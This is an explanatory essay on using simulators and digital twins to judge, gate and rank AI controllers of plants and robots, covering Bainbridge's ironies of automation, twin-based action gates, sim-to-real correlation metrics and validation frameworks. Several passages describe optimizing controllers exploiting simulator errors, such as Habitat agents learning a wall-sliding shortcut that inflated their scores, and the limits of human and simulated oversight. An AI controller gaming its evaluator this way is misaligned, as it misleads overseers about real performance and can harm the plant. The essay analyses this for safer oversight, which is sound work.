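# Simulators and digital twins as judges of AI controllers

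## AI controllers, plant simulations and the question of who judges

Simulators and digital twins are computer models of physical systems such as chemical reactors, data-centre cooling systems and robots. Engineers have long used them to train operators and test control software. A more recent proposal is to use detailed simulations, instead of human operators, to decide whether to accept an AI system's actions when it runs a plant in ways the operators cannot follow.

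The *plant* is the physical system under control, for example a chemical reactor in which two liquids react in a stirred tank and a cooling jacket carries away the heat they give off. The *controller* turns measurements into actions on the plant. Researchers in reinforcement learning, the training of software by trial and reward, usually call it a *policy*. Suppose the controller is an AI system that reads the tank's sensors and sets a new target temperature once a minute. If it sets the target too low, the reaction slows and output falls, but if it sets the target too high, the reaction may release heat faster than the jacket can remove it.

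A *simulator* is a program that predicts how the plant will respond to the controller's actions. Its builders may write it from physics, using mass and energy balances for the tank, or fit it to recorded data, usually with a neural network. A simulator fitted to data is called a *world model*. Each run produces a trace, which *Developing AI Agents with Simulated Data* (Liu and David, 2026) defines as a record of how the simulated system behaves over time.

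A *digital twin* is a simulator of one particular plant, kept up to date with that plant's measurements. Some engineers use the term more strictly. *From Detection to Action* (Vyas, Gill and colleagues, 2026) adopts a scheme in which a digital model has no automatic link to the plant, a digital shadow receives plant data automatically, and a digital twin also sends data back. For judging a controller, the incoming data matter most. If a cooling jacket had lost a tenth of its capacity since the spring, a model without fresh measurements would still make forecasts as if the jacket had its original capacity.

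The *judge* is the person or system that accepts or refuses a controller or a single action, such as a shift operator, another AI model or a simulator. A simulator by itself only produces a forecast, such as a temperature curve for the next two hours, so somebody has to write down which curves are acceptable. Vyas and colleagues wrote rules covering safety interlocks (automatic locks against dangerous combinations of settings), recovery time, overshoot of the target and how fast valves may move. A simulated judge is therefore always a model plus a list of criteria, and either can be wrong.

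### Why an operator may be unable to judge

In the 2010s, an AI system began recommending cooling settings for Google's data centres, and managers judged whether to use them. This cut the energy used for cooling by around 40 percent. Google then effectively handed control to the algorithm, according to MIT Technology Review's *Google just gave control over data center cooling to an AI* (2018). Google's *Safety-first AI for autonomous data center cooling and industrial control* says that every five minutes the system takes a snapshot from thousands of sensors, predicts how different combinations of actions would change energy use, and picks the combination that uses the least energy within a set of safety constraints. A local control system verifies the actions, and human operators supervise.

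SKYbrary, an aviation-safety reference site, reproduces a standard scale for such shifts in control. At one level, the computer acts only if the human approves. At the next, the human has a limited time to veto the action, and at the third, the computer acts and then informs the human. The reactor's engineer would have less than a minute to veto each decision. An eight-hour shift contains 480 of these decisions, and an engineer who needed five minutes to think each one through could consider only 96.

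The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge made the general argument in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). She reasoned that if people can fully specify a decision, a computer can make it faster than a person, across more dimensions and by more exact criteria, so no person can check in real time that the computer is following its rules. The operator can still ask whether the decisions look acceptable. But if the owners installed the computer because human judgement was inadequate to the task, it is hard to see on what grounds the operator would overrule it. "The human monitor has been given an impossible task," she wrote. Her argument is stronger for a neural network trained by trial and reward, because it has no written rules that an operator could look up.

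She also observed that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. Operators who run a process by hand, she added, keep a mental picture of its current state. That picture takes time to build, so some came in fifteen to thirty minutes before their shift. Someone who only watches the automatic system has no such picture when an alarm sounds. To avoid this problem, the computer can be made to decide by methods and at a pace that the operator can follow, but the plant may then lose some of the performance for which its owners bought the computer.

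Delay also makes a controller harder to judge. If the controller changes a target at 10:00, the harm may not show until 10:40. By then it has made forty more changes, and nobody can tell from the chart which change caused the harm. Bainbridge noted that automatic control can also hide a fault, because it counteracts the drift that would have revealed it.

Some correct control strategies look like mistakes. In the reactor that Vyas and colleagues simulated, one possible fault is fouling, which gradually impairs heat transfer to the jacket. The control loop responds by opening the coolant valve further and further. Once extra cooling stops helping, the effective remedy is to cut the feed so that the reaction produces less heat, though this also lowers output. An operator responsible for output could easily mistake that for a malfunction. A capable controller's strange moves may be sensible,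 as here, or they may be errors, and the two can look identical on a control-room screen.

People can judge a controller by its results, by letting it run the plant for three months and then comparing the yield and the incident log. But this requires handing over the plant before they know how well the controller works. Even modest trials on equipment take time, and *Integrating Large Language Model Agents with Digital Twins for Industrial Autonomous Systems* (2026) gives the slowness and laborious set-up of experiments on physical hardware as a reason for moving them into simulation.

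### Training ground, gate and judge

Engineers put simulators to several uses that are easy to run together, and an error in the model does different harm in each.

During training, the simulator stands in for the plant. In each cycle, the controller tries a setting, the simulator returns the result, and the training procedure adjusts the controller. *AI Simulation by Digital Twins* (Liu and David, 2025), a survey of 22 studies of twins in this role, lists their advantages as control, safety and low cost. A simulated tank, for example, can boil over repeatedly without hurting anyone. The persistent difficulty is the *sim-to-real gap*, the difference between a controller's performance in the simulator and its performance on the plant. It arises because simulators tend to leave out things like friction, noise and sensor delay. However, a controller that has learned bad habits in a flawed simulator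 still has to pass testing before it is used on the plant.

When a simulator acts as a gate, every action from the controller must pass through it before reaching the plant. People still choose the controller, set its objective and write the limits. *Autonomous Control Leveraging LLMs* (2025) uses a digital twin this way to check the actions of a controller built on a large language model. *A Survey on Evaluating Quality and Trustworthiness in LLM-Generated Data* (2026) mentions power-grid control policies that run inside a twin first, where numerical solvers check stability and safety.

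When a simulator is the judge, its result is final. The result may apply to a single action or to a whole controller, as when a company runs the old controller and a new one in the twin and installs whichever scores better. Nobody checks again after a pass, so if the model is wrong, the error will first show up in the plant itself. A gate is already the judge of every action it passes if those actions go straight to the valves with no person watching.

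### A published gate, step by step

Sergio Cruzes, an optical-network engineer, describes such a gate in unusual detail in *Sustainability-Constrained Workload Orchestration for Sovereign AI Infrastructure* (2026). The plant is a group of data centres and the fibre network between them. The controller is an optimizer that decides which site runs each computing job and which route its traffic takes. Each cycle lasts five to fifteen minutes.

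The system first measures power draw, temperatures, cooling water and the state of the network links. If a safety-critical reading is out of date, it substitutes a pessimistic value, and if no safe substitute exists, it stops optimizing until fresh data arrive. It then uses the measurements to estimate the current state and make a short forecast. The optimizer excludes sites that break a carbon limit and looks for the arrangement of the remaining sites with the lowest carbon emissions and water use.

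The optimizer uses a simplified, linear model of the data centres because it could not otherwise solve the problem in time. This model leaves out heat build-up, brief power spikes and the quality of the optical signal, which the twin includes. The twin simulates the proposed arrangement and checks whether the cooling can cope, the power supply stays stable, the network becomes congested, and the arrangement follows rules on where data may go. If any check fails, the twin reports the violation, and the optimizer adds a constraint that excludes the failed proposal (called a *cut*) and solves the problem again.

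In symbols, let $U_k$ be the set of actions still open at attempt $k$ and $J(u)$ the cost of action $u$. The optimizer proposes

$$u_k=\arg\min_{u\in U_k}J(u),$$

that is, the cheapest action still open. If the twin's forecast for $u_k$ stays inside every limit, the action goes to the plant. If it does not, the optimizer removes a set $C_k$ that contains $u_k$, so that $U_{k+1}=U_k\setminus C_k$, and tries again. The loop ends with a pass or when the time for the cycle runs out, in which case the current arrangement stays in place and an operator receives an alert. After a pass, the system applies the change to the computers and the network together. It then compares the measured results with its forecasts, which is how a drifting forecast model comes to light.

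Each cycle leaves time for several attempts. In a benchmark with eight sites and twenty classes of job, Cruzes found a median solving time of 0.12 seconds and a worst case of 60 seconds, compared with a cycle of 300 seconds. Even in the worst case, five solutions would fit in a cycle, or fewer once the twin's own runs are counted.

The same loop works for the reactor, except that a cut on a continuous setting has to remove a range of values. Suppose that the tank must never exceed 95 °C and that output rises with temperature. The optimizer proposes a target of 92 °C, and the twin forecasts a peak of 97 °C on the way there. If the cut removed only the value 92, the optimizer could propose 91.99 next, so the cut removes, say, everything above 90. The optimizer then proposes exactly 90, the twin forecasts a peak of 94.6 °C, and the action goes through. If the twin reads half a degree low, the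 real tank reaches 95.1 °C. This is a *false pass*, in which the simulator shows an acceptable result but the plant fails. In a *false failure*, the simulator shows a failure that the plant would not have had, and output is lost unnecessarily. The loop returns roughly the action the optimizer ranks best among those the twin accepts. Such actions often lie close to a limit, where a small error in the twin can hide a violation.

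Cruzes says the loop guarantees that no unvalidated action reaches the infrastructure. This is true only in the sense that the twin has approved every action. His evaluation makes qualitative comparisons in three scenarios to examine the benefit of planning computing and network together, and it doesn't test how many bad actions the twin would catch. Vyas and colleagues built a similar gate for their simulated reactor, with a language model in place of the optimizer and a hard-coded fallback after five failed retries. Their stated aim was to divide the operator's duties, including checking, among software agents.

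### The case for a simulated judge

There is a good case for using a simulation as the judge. A simulation of a stirred tank covers two hours of operation in far less than two hours, so it can finish before the next decision is due. It is also repeatable. Two controllers can face the same heat wave, pump failure and sensor noise, and an engineer can run the case again if somebody disputes the result. Human operators can't offer that repeatability, because they vary from shift to shift, for example in how they have slept. Bainbridge's half-hour limit on attention also doesn't apply to a program.

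Controllers built on language models can give readable reasons for each decision, which Vyas and colleagues count among the advantages of using one. But an explanation can be fluent and mistaken, and a hurried person may accept an action because the explanation sounds competent. The explanation can't affect the result of a physical simulation, which takes in only physical quantities such as temperatures, flows and valve positions.

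Perhaps the strongest argument for testing AI controllers in a simulator is that it can stage accidents. Engineers are not allowed to jam the cooling valve of a working reactor to see how a new controller responds, but they can do so routinely in a simulation. However, unknown faults cannot be simulated, as Bainbridge pointed out about simulators for training operators, so the simulator tests a controller only on accidents that someone thought of. Even a predictable fault may have unknown effects if no plant has yet experienced it. Vyas and colleagues acknowledge the same limits in their digital twin.

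Simulators have to be compared with real human judges, not with an ideal inspector who has unlimited time. Bainbridge knew of an automated plant where managers had to be present on the night shift, because otherwise the operators switched the process to manual. Those operators were judging the controller too, perhaps for reasons that had little to do with how well it ran. But *The ironies of human factors* (2025) argues that few of engineers' own safety measures would work without the variability of human performance, which engineers tend to treat as a defect to remove. An operator who hears a pump rattling knows something that may not be in the twin. Designers also make mistakes, so a simulator may well replace the operator's errors with theirs.

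An operator's lapses can occur more or less anywhere, whereas a fixed error in a simulator stays in the same place on every run, so each retry is another chance to land on it. A controller that searches for the best-scoring action can find the error without any intention to deceive, especially if engineers trained it in the same simulator that now judges it. Comparing simulators with tired operators leaves out the possibility that the system being judged is good at finding where the simulation is wrong.

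## How well a simulation ranks controllers

A company that uses a digital twin to choose between an old controller and a new one assumes that the one that scores better in simulation will also do better on the plant. Engineers often justify this assumption by saying that the simulator has "high fidelity", but that term covers three properties, and a simulator can have one without the others.

Realism of detail is how much of the plant the simulator reproduces, such as the swirl of liquid around the stirrer or, in a robot simulator, the shadows on the floor. Prediction error is the gap between the simulator's forecast and the plant's measurements when both receive the same actions. *Predictivity* is how well the simulator's ranking of controllers matches their ranking on the plant.

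A twin that overstates every controller's energy use by 5 percent still ranks the controllers correctly by energy use. Another twin might match last year's temperature records to a tenth of a degree and still rank two controllers wrongly, because one of them runs the tank in a way that last year's operators never tried. *Sim2Real Predictivity* (Kadian, Truong et al., 2020) argued that researchers should judge simulators primarily by predictivity, ahead of visual or physical realism, and proposed a way to measure it.

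### Measuring agreement

Their Sim-vs-Real Correlation Coefficient (SRCC) needs several policies that have run both in simulation and in reality. If policy $i$ scores $s_i$ in the simulator and $r_i$ on the robot, and $\bar s$ and $\bar r$ are the averages over all the policies, then

$$\text{SRCC}=\frac{\sum_i (s_i-\bar s)(r_i-\bar r)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (s_i-\bar s)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i (r_i-\bar r)^2}}$$

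This is the ordinary Pearson correlation. It equals 1 when the pairs of scores lie on a rising straight line, and it is near 0 when there is no linear relation. A negative value means policies with better simulated scores tended to do worse in reality.

The SRCC does not show how costly a wrong choice would be. Swapping two policies of nearly equal quality does little harm, while ranking a poor policy above an excellent one may do a lot. Several later studies therefore add the Mean Maximum Rank Violation (MMRV). For each policy, one finds all the others that the simulator places on the wrong side of it and takes the largest real gap among those pairs. The MMRV is the average of these gaps over all $n$ policies:

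$$\text{MMRV}=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max_{j}\;|r_i-r_j|\cdot\mathbf 1\big[(s_i<s_j)\neq(r_i<r_j)\big]$$

The bracket is 1 if the simulator orders the pair wrongly and 0 otherwise. In the following example, two imaginary simulators score the same three policies.

| | Policy A | Policy B | Policy C | SRCC | MMRV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real success rate | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.45 | | |
| Simulator X | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.94 | 0.033 |
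| Simulator Y | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.267 |

Simulator X reverses B and C, whose real scores differ by 0.05. That gap counts once for B and once for C, and A has no violation, so the MMRV is (0 + 0.05 + 0.05)/3 = 0.033. Simulator Y reverses A and B, whose real scores differ by 0.40, so its MMRV is (0.40 + 0.40 + 0)/3 = 0.267. A company that installed the top-scoring policy would get A if it used simulator X, but B if it used simulator Y. A succeeds nine times in ten and B succeeds half the time. Spearman's rank correlation, which applies the Pearson formula to the ranks instead of the scores, is 0.5 for both simulators because each swaps one neighbouring pair.

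A good ranking doesn't establish that a controller is good enough. If a simulator scored every policy 0.20 too low, its SRCC would be 1 and its MMRV 0, but a policy that really scores 0.95 would get 0.75 in simulation and fail a threshold of 0.80. Averages also hide rare accidents, because a controller that overheats the tank once in a thousand runs has almost the same success rate as one that never does.

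### The Habitat study

Kadian and colleagues applied their measure to Habitat, a simulator in which software agents navigate 3D scans of real buildings. A 2019 navigation contest had scored agents entirely in Habitat, and the team wanted to know whether such results would hold on a robot.

They trained nine navigation models in Habitat by reinforcement learning, for 500 million steps each. Each model was given the distance and direction of a point and had to stop within 0.2 metres of it. The models differed in their sensors and in the simulator settings used during training. They then set up cardboard obstacles in a 6.5 by 10 metre room, in three layouts, and scanned each layout into Habitat so that the simulated and real tests used the same room. They tested each model three times on each of five routes in each layout, which made 405 runs on a small wheeled robot and another 405 in simulation.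 The real runs took 40.5 hours, while the simulated runs took less than a minute.

With the contest's settings, the SRCC for success was 0.18. All but one of the models reached the goal almost every time in simulation, so their simulated scores barely distinguished them, while their success on the robot varied widely. Success weighted by path length (SPL), a finer score that gives more credit for shorter routes, had an SRCC of 0.603, with 9 of the 36 pairs of models in the wrong order.

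One cause was that Habitat let agents slide along a wall after driving into it, as many video games do to make human control smoother. The SPL calculation then counted only the straight line between the agent's positions before and after the slide, even where that line cut through the wall. Some agents learned to use this as a shortcut, and their measured routes could be shorter than the shortest possible one. The real robot stopped when its bumper touched an obstacle, so it couldn't use the shortcut.

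Three of the nine models had trained with sliding switched on, but sliding also raised the scores of models that had trained without it. One model that used only a colour camera scored 0.69 in the simulated room with sliding, 0.42 there without it, and 0.44 on the robot.

The team then searched 22 combinations of settings for the highest SRCC. The combinations paired sliding on or off with eleven levels of random error in the agent's movements. The best had no sliding and no movement error. It raised the SRCC to 0.844 for success and 0.875 for SPL, and the number of wrongly ordered pairs fell from 9 to 5. The MMRV, calculated from the published SPL scores, fell from about 0.11 to 0.04.

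The most predictive setting had the simulated robot move exactly as commanded, which real robots never do. The team suspected that their model of movement error did not match the real robot's errors. Visual detail did matter, though, and deleting 5 percent of the triangles in the room's 3D scan lowered the SRCC by 23 percent.

The 0.844 correlation is probably somewhat inflated, because the team chose the settings that best suited these nine models and then reported the correlation for the same nine. A tenth model might have fitted less well. Despite the low correlation under the contest settings, the model with the best real SPL also came first in simulation, though only by 0.81 to 0.80. After the retuning, it led by 0.70 to 0.64.

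### Learned simulators and rebuilt scenes

In 2025 and 2026, many ranking studies tested robot arms. The controllers are often *vision-language-action* models, neural networks that take camera images and a written instruction and output movements. Some researchers avoid building each simulated scene by hand by training a video model to generate the camera images that the robot's actions would produce. The controller responds to each generated image with another action, and at the end a person or an AI model scores the video. Other researchers automatically reconstruct a real scene as 3D objects in a physics engine.

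In *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025), Choromanski, Devin and colleagues at Google DeepMind adapted the company's Veo video model to simulate a two-armed robot. They compared eight versions of a policy on 80 combinations of scene and instruction, and people marked each eight-second episode as a success or a failure. The simulated ranking closely followed the real one, but the simulated success rates were lower than the real ones. In some videos, an object appeared out of nowhere while the gripper was handling another.

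They also edited the starting images to add a coloured cloth, small or large toys as distractions, or an unfamiliar object to pick up, and then rebuilt those scenes in the laboratory. For one policy, the simulated and real success rates under these changes had a Pearson correlation of 0.86 and an MMRV of 0.06. These figures measure how well the simulation ranks kinds of disturbance, not controllers. When the team compared five versions of the policy under each change, simulated and real results agreed strongly for backgrounds and distractions. The versions were harder to tell apart with unfamiliar objects because all of them did badly.

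The team used the same method to stage hazards. In one generated scene, the robot was told to grab a red block quickly, and its gripper touched a person's hand. In another, it closed a laptop without first removing a pair of scissors. The team repeated these scenes with real props and observed the same unsafe behaviour. This is good evidence that failures found in simulation can be real. However, the team repeated only scenes that had failed in simulation, so the rate of false passes is unknown. Estimating it would require also running the scenes that looked safe.

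In *RoboWorld*, Jeon, Ye and colleagues (2026) compared a video simulator with RoboArena, a public leaderboard based on trials with real robots. They started each simulated episode from the first camera images of a real trial, ran it for 30 seconds and had the AI model GPT-4o score the policy's progress from 0 to 5. They told GPT-4o to give credit for progress made before the video went wrong, for example because an object vanished. When they kept the same simulator but scored only success or failure, the Spearman correlation with the leaderboard fell from 0.970 to 0.922.

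In *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation*, Wang, Syed and colleagues (2026) built a small video simulator that runs on a single graphics card. They ran four types of policy, at several stages of training, from the same starting positions in the simulator and in reality. On three of the four tasks, the simulated scores tended to be slightly higher than the real ones, whereas the Veo simulator's scores were too low. A fixed pass mark would therefore be too lenient in Wang and colleagues' simulator and too strict in Veo. Wang and colleagues drew the starting positions from the range of situations used to train their simulator, so the results cover only familiar conditions.

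In *SimFoundry*, Ranawaka, Wong and colleagues (2026) turned a video of a real table into a physics simulation. When they tested the same policies in PolaRiS, an earlier system for rebuilding scenes, the Pearson correlation was more than 0.59 lower. *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) compares three existing physics simulators (VLA-Arena, SIMPLER and REALM) on matched tabletop tasks.

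| Study | Policies compared | Size of the test | Agreement with real robots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choromanski and colleagues | 8 versions of one policy | 5 tasks; over 1,600 real trials in the whole study | Described as strong |
| Jeon and colleagues | 8 | 4,186 simulated episodes | Pearson 0.989, Spearman 0.970 |
| Wang and colleagues | 4 types, at several training stages | 4 tasks, 20 starting positions each | Described as strong |
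| Ranawaka and colleagues | 5 on four tasks, 3 on three harder tasks | 7 tasks | Mean Pearson 0.911, MMRV 0.018 |
| *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* | 5 | 9 tasks; 11,800 simulated and 1,115 real trials | Mean Spearman 0.575 (VLA-Arena), 0.40 (SIMPLER), 0.70 (REALM) |

The comparison of three simulators is a useful check on the high figures, because its authors were not promoting a simulator of their own. It also breaks the averages down by type of disturbance. When the wording of the instructions changed, VLA-Arena ranked all five policies in the right order. When lighting and other visual conditions changed, its rank correlation with reality was zero. An average can therefore hide the fact that a simulator ranks controllers well under one kind of change but no better than chance under another.

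All these correlations were computed from only a few policies. With three policies, as on Ranawaka and colleagues' harder tasks, a high correlation can easily arise by chance. The real scores are also uncertain. In the three-simulator comparison, each policy had five real trials per task for each type of disturbance, which gives 45 trials per type over the nine tasks. A success rate from 45 independent trials has a standard error of up to about 7 percentage points, so the real trials may put two similar policies in the wrong order.

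Some published correlations do not compare simulated and real performance in the same conditions. Jeon and colleagues edited their starting images to look like a spacecraft, a mine tunnel, a nuclear facility and other extreme places. Nobody had run the policies in those places, so the reported correlation of 0.970 is with the ordinary RoboArena leaderboard. If one policy coped much worse in a mine, an accurate simulator would rank it lower there, and this correlation would fall. A high value may only mean that the edited surroundings made little difference in the video model.

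*BWM* (2026), a report on another learned simulator, ranks several policies and correlates their scores with those from a physics simulator. The two simulators could agree and both be wrong about how the policies perform on a physical robot. The report also gives a correlation of 0.908 with a physical robot, but this comes from a single policy on different tasks, so it reflects which tasks are hard for that policy and does not test whether the simulator can rank controllers.

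### Policies trained in the simulator that ranks them

A correlation applies only to the policies used to calculate it. In the 2025–2026 rankings, most of the policies had learned from recordings of real robots, and their developers had not tuned them to score well in the simulator under test. The simulator's errors affected their scores, but the policies had not learned to exploit those errors, as a controller can when it trains in the simulator that evaluates it. The first thing to check about a published correlation is whether anyone optimized the ranked policies against the simulator. If nobody did, a high correlation is weak evidence that the simulator can rank policies that were optimized that way.

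Silwal, Yadav and colleagues (2023), in *What Do We Learn from a Large-Scale Study of Pre-Trained Visual Representations*, report a comparison close to the one needed. They tested five pre-trained vision networks, which turn camera images into a compact description for a policy to use. For four tasks with robot arms and fingers, they trained one set of policies on simulated demonstrations and a matching set on real ones. The SRCC between the first set's scores in simulation and the second set's scores on the robots was 0.895. For an existing simulated benchmark, whose tasks and training conditions they had not matched to the robots, the SRCC was −0.475.

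Most of the simulation-trained policies failed when they ran on the robots. For moving the arm to a given position, the success rates of all five fell from between 80 and 97 percent in simulation to zero. For lifting a bottle, they fell from between 70 and 87 percent to zero. These policies had learned by copying demonstrations rather than by searching for a high score, so they probably failed because real images and movements differed from the simulated ones. Their simulated scores were almost useless for predicting their real performance, even though the simulator appeared highly predictive when the team used it to compare vision networks.

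Even for comparing the networks, the correlation of 0.895 overstates how well the simulation matches reality. It treats every combination of network and task as a separate point, so part of the agreement comes from some tasks being easier than others both in simulation and in reality. If each network's published scores are averaged over the four tasks, the correlation across the five networks is about 0.63.

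The fifth task was to navigate to a place shown in a photograph. Silwal and colleagues trained the policies in Habitat by reinforcement learning, and the best one succeeded in nine of its ten real episodes, so a policy trained in a simulator can still work in the real world. But the three policies that did best in simulation succeeded 60, 61 and 60 percent of the time there, and 50, 60 and 90 percent of the time in reality. Ten episodes are too few to measure the real rates precisely, but the simulated rates gave no reason to prefer the policy that did best in reality. A plant's owner is more likely to have to choose among several good controllers than to tell good ones from bad ones, and that choice is harder.

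Ranawaka and colleagues tested a general-purpose policy that had not trained in their simulator, and it succeeded in 30 percent of simulated trials and 28 percent of real ones. They then trained two policies on simulated demonstrations. One succeeded in 51 percent of simulated trials and 45 percent of real ones, and the other in 61 and 46 percent. The simulator ranked the three policies correctly, and the real improvement from training was large. But the gap between simulated and real success grew from 2 points to 6 and then 15, and the two trained policies, which were 10 points apart in simulation, were only 1 point apart on the robot.

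Briefly training the policies in a simulator can improve how well it ranks them. In the three-simulator comparison, light training in REALM raised the mean rank correlation with reality from 0.70 to 0.875. A likely reason is that unfamiliar-looking simulated images no longer lowered the scores of policies trained on real ones. Ten demonstrations per task worked best. After twenty, the simulator predicted which disturbances were most harmful less accurately than it did without this training.

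Wang and colleagues found that two types of policy did about as well when trained only on demonstrations from inside their video simulator as when trained on real ones. The average task scores were 87.9 percent with simulated demonstrations against 90.3 with real ones for the first type, and 76.2 against 73.6 for the second. A third type did worse, at 73.1 against 88.8. However, the simulated demonstrations came from a person steering the robot towards a sensible goal, not from an algorithm searching for whatever actions scored best.

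The Habitat study is the hardest test among the rankings, because reinforcement learning had optimized all nine models in Habitat. The SRCC for success reached 0.844 after the retuning, which is encouraging because six of those models had trained without sliding, in settings fairly close to the final ones. However, the team needed 405 runs on a real robot to measure how poor the original ranking was and to choose better settings, and any error that those runs did not expose would have stayed in the simulator.

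A plant's owner could run the same kind of test on a digital twin by saving copies of the AI controller at several stages of its training in the twin, running each one cautiously on the plant, and calculating the SRCC and MMRV for those copies. Figures from older, hand-tuned controllers could not replace these. If the twin's scores kept rising from one copy to the next while the plant's results levelled off or fell, the owner would know roughly how much training in the twin makes its ranking unreliable.

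## What a validated simulation is entitled to decide

Even a digital twin that ranked every controller correctly would rank them by a score that people had defined. Accepting a controller requires predicting what the plant will do and judging whether that outcome is acceptable. A simulator supplies only the prediction. When the reactor's twin forecast a peak of 94.6 °C, the action passed because somebody had set the limit at 95 °C.

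In *Formal Verification of Digital Twins with the Temporal Logic of Actions*, Huang, Topcu and colleagues use a mathematical description of a twin with separate entries for the "quantities of interest", which the model estimates, and the "reward", which scores performance against goals such as safety or cost.

Suppose the twin correctly forecasts that controller A will make 100 tonnes of product a day and vent 30 kilograms of solvent vapour, while controller B will make 96 tonnes and vent 10 kilograms. The company scores each controller as tonnes of product minus $w$ times kilograms of vapour. If $w$ is 0.1, A wins by 97 to 95. If $w$ is 0.3, B wins by 93 to 91. A better twin would not help choose between these weights, because the choice depends on how much output people would give up to keep a kilogram of vapour out of the air.

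If the twin doesn't calculate vapour, A wins by 100 to 96 however harmful people think the vapour is. A harm can affect the result only if the model has a variable for it. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024), a proposal for approving AI systems by mathematical proof, therefore requires a model detailed enough to express the safety rules that people care about. It adds that even a perfect model of physics would not reveal whether a molecule is toxic, because that also depends on facts about human cells that only observation can supply.

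Dalrymple and colleagues think collective deliberation should ideally set the acceptable level of risk. People who live downwind of the reactor might choose a higher $w$ than its owner would.

### Validation for a stated use

Engineers check a simulator's predictions in two ways. *Verification* tests whether the program correctly carries out the equations or rules its builders chose, and *validation* tests whether those equations or rules match the plant closely enough for a particular purpose. A program could solve its heat-balance equations to ten decimal places and still fail validation because it uses the wrong cooling capacity for the jacket.

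Huang and colleagues worked on verification, using the twin of an unmanned aircraft. They asked, for example, what happens if two sensor messages arrive in the wrong order. They reduced the twin to a finite set of states so a program could check every possible transition between them. This usually means rounding continuous readings to whole numbers, which would be too coarse for the reactor, since 94.6 °C and 95.1 °C both round to 95. Such a check can guarantee that the twin handles late messages properly, but it can't show that the twin's physics matches the aircraft's.

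A model's purpose, or *context of use*, is the decision it will inform and the part its results will play in that decision. A twin might be accurate enough to schedule cleaning of the jacket but not to approve a controller that runs close to the temperature limit. Singh, Mahmoud and Murillo (2026) likewise hold in *AI Sandboxes* that a simulator's fidelity can be judged only in relation to a particular claim.

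Successful validation supports a claim about stated quantities over a stated range of operating conditions. For the reactor, the claim might be that the twin predicts tank temperature to within 1 °C when the feed is between 40 and 60 litres a minute and the coolant is between 8 and 20 °C. It would not cover the amount of by-product, which nobody compared. It may not cover every combination inside those ranges either. If the plant has only run at high feed in winter, when the coolant is cold, the records contain no example of high feed with warm coolant. A controller that tries this combination is operating outside the validated conditions, even though the feed and coolant readings are each within range.

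A simulator trained on records of normal operation can also get cause and effect wrong. Operators open the coolant valve when the tank is getting hot, so the records show high temperatures when the valve is open. A model that learned only this association might predict that opening the valve heats the tank. It could forecast the temperature quite well while operators control the valve, yet be useless for judging a controller that moves the valve for other reasons. Researchers at the University of York draw a similar distinction for self-driving vehicles: a model may learn that crashes are more common in poor visibility, but safety engineers need to know what happens to a given vehicle when visibility gets worse. They also say that a vehicle validated under particular conditions must keep checking on the road that those conditions still hold.

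### The assumption gate and the weakest link

Singh and colleagues at Fujitsu Research of Europe published a framework in June 2026 for deciding how much a test result can support. It covers *AI sandboxes*, their term for controlled and monitored environments for testing AI systems at limited risk. Simulators and digital twins can both serve as sandboxes. Under the framework, a proper claim names the environment, the assumptions, the scenarios, the measured property and the uncertainty. The result then "supports, but does not by itself prove" a claim about the system in real use.

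Between the result and that wider claim stands what they call an assumption gate, with six kinds of assumption that testers must state and defend. For the reactor, these might be:

| Assumption | What the testers would have to defend |
|---|---|
| Fidelity | The twin reproduces the heat release, sensor delays and valve limits that matter for the claim |
| Coverage | The simulated cases include the faults and feed qualities that the plant will meet |
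| Observability | The tests record the quantities that would reveal a failure |
| Containment | A failed test cannot harm the real plant, for example through a live data link |
| Transfer | There is a reason, such as matching plant trials, to expect the same result on the plant |
| Governance | Outsiders can inspect the records and approvals |

To combine the evidence, Singh and colleagues grade the sandbox on fifteen properties as Absent, Weak, Moderate or Strong. They then pick out the properties that are necessary for the claim, meaning that a failure in any one of them would make the claim invalid. If $D$ is the claim, $\text{Rel}(D)$ the set of necessary properties and $e(d)$ the grade for property $d$, the support for the claim is

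$$E(D)=\min_{d\in \text{Rel}(D)} e(d)$$

The evidence for a claim is only as strong as its weakest necessary part. One of their worked cases considers the claim that a driving system with a high success rate across a set of scenarios in CARLA, a driving simulator, is ready for safe use in cities. They grade CARLA as Strong for control over the scenarios and Moderate for fidelity. They grade it Weak for timing, because it does not run in real time, and Weak for transfer, because nobody has matched the results to real driving. Both timing and transfer are necessary, so the support for the claim is Weak, and success in another thousand CARLA scenarios would not change the grade. The result supports only the claim that the system handles the modelled scenarios in CARLA.

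More realism does not always strengthen a claim either. In a second case, a program detects cyberattacks on SWaT, a physical water-treatment testbed with real pumps and controllers. The testbed receives six Strong grades, but the claim that the detector would protect a different plant is still graded Weak, because SWaT is one plant with one recorded set of attacks.

The rule is easy to apply, but its result depends heavily on which properties count as necessary. Singh and colleagues say the CARLA results give Strong support to a more modest claim, that a new version of the software still handles the old scenarios. But engineers testing that claim would presumably want to repeat the old runs exactly, and CARLA's grade for reproducibility is only Moderate. If reproducibility counts as necessary, the support drops to Moderate.

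The rule may also be less cautious than Singh and colleagues suggest when they call it a conservative lower bound, because weaknesses can add up. If a claim depends on two independent assumptions, each with a 90 percent chance of being true, the chance that both are true is only 81 percent. The weakest grade is therefore better treated as an upper bound on what the evidence supports.

### Official standards and optimized controllers

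Singh and colleagues tie the choice of necessary properties to official standards to make it less arbitrary. For a claim about road vehicles, they derive fidelity, scenario coverage and transfer from the vehicle-safety standards ISO 26262 and SOTIF. For industrial control, they derive realistic networks and simulated attacks and faults from the cybersecurity standard IEC 62443. A reactor's owner who started from the industrial-control list would still have to add the accuracy of the heat-release model.

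Other standards and regulations address the credibility of simulations directly. ASME's V&V 40, a standard for computer models of medical devices, calls for more evidence when a decision relies heavily on the model or when a wrong decision could do serious harm. NASA's standard for models and simulations, NASA-STD-7009, requires engineers to report a model's credibility to decision-makers along with its results. The European Union's rules for approving fully automated vehicles accept virtual tests if the manufacturer shows its simulation tools are credible for the purpose. Guidelines from UNECE, the United Nations body that sets international vehicle rules, take a similar approach.

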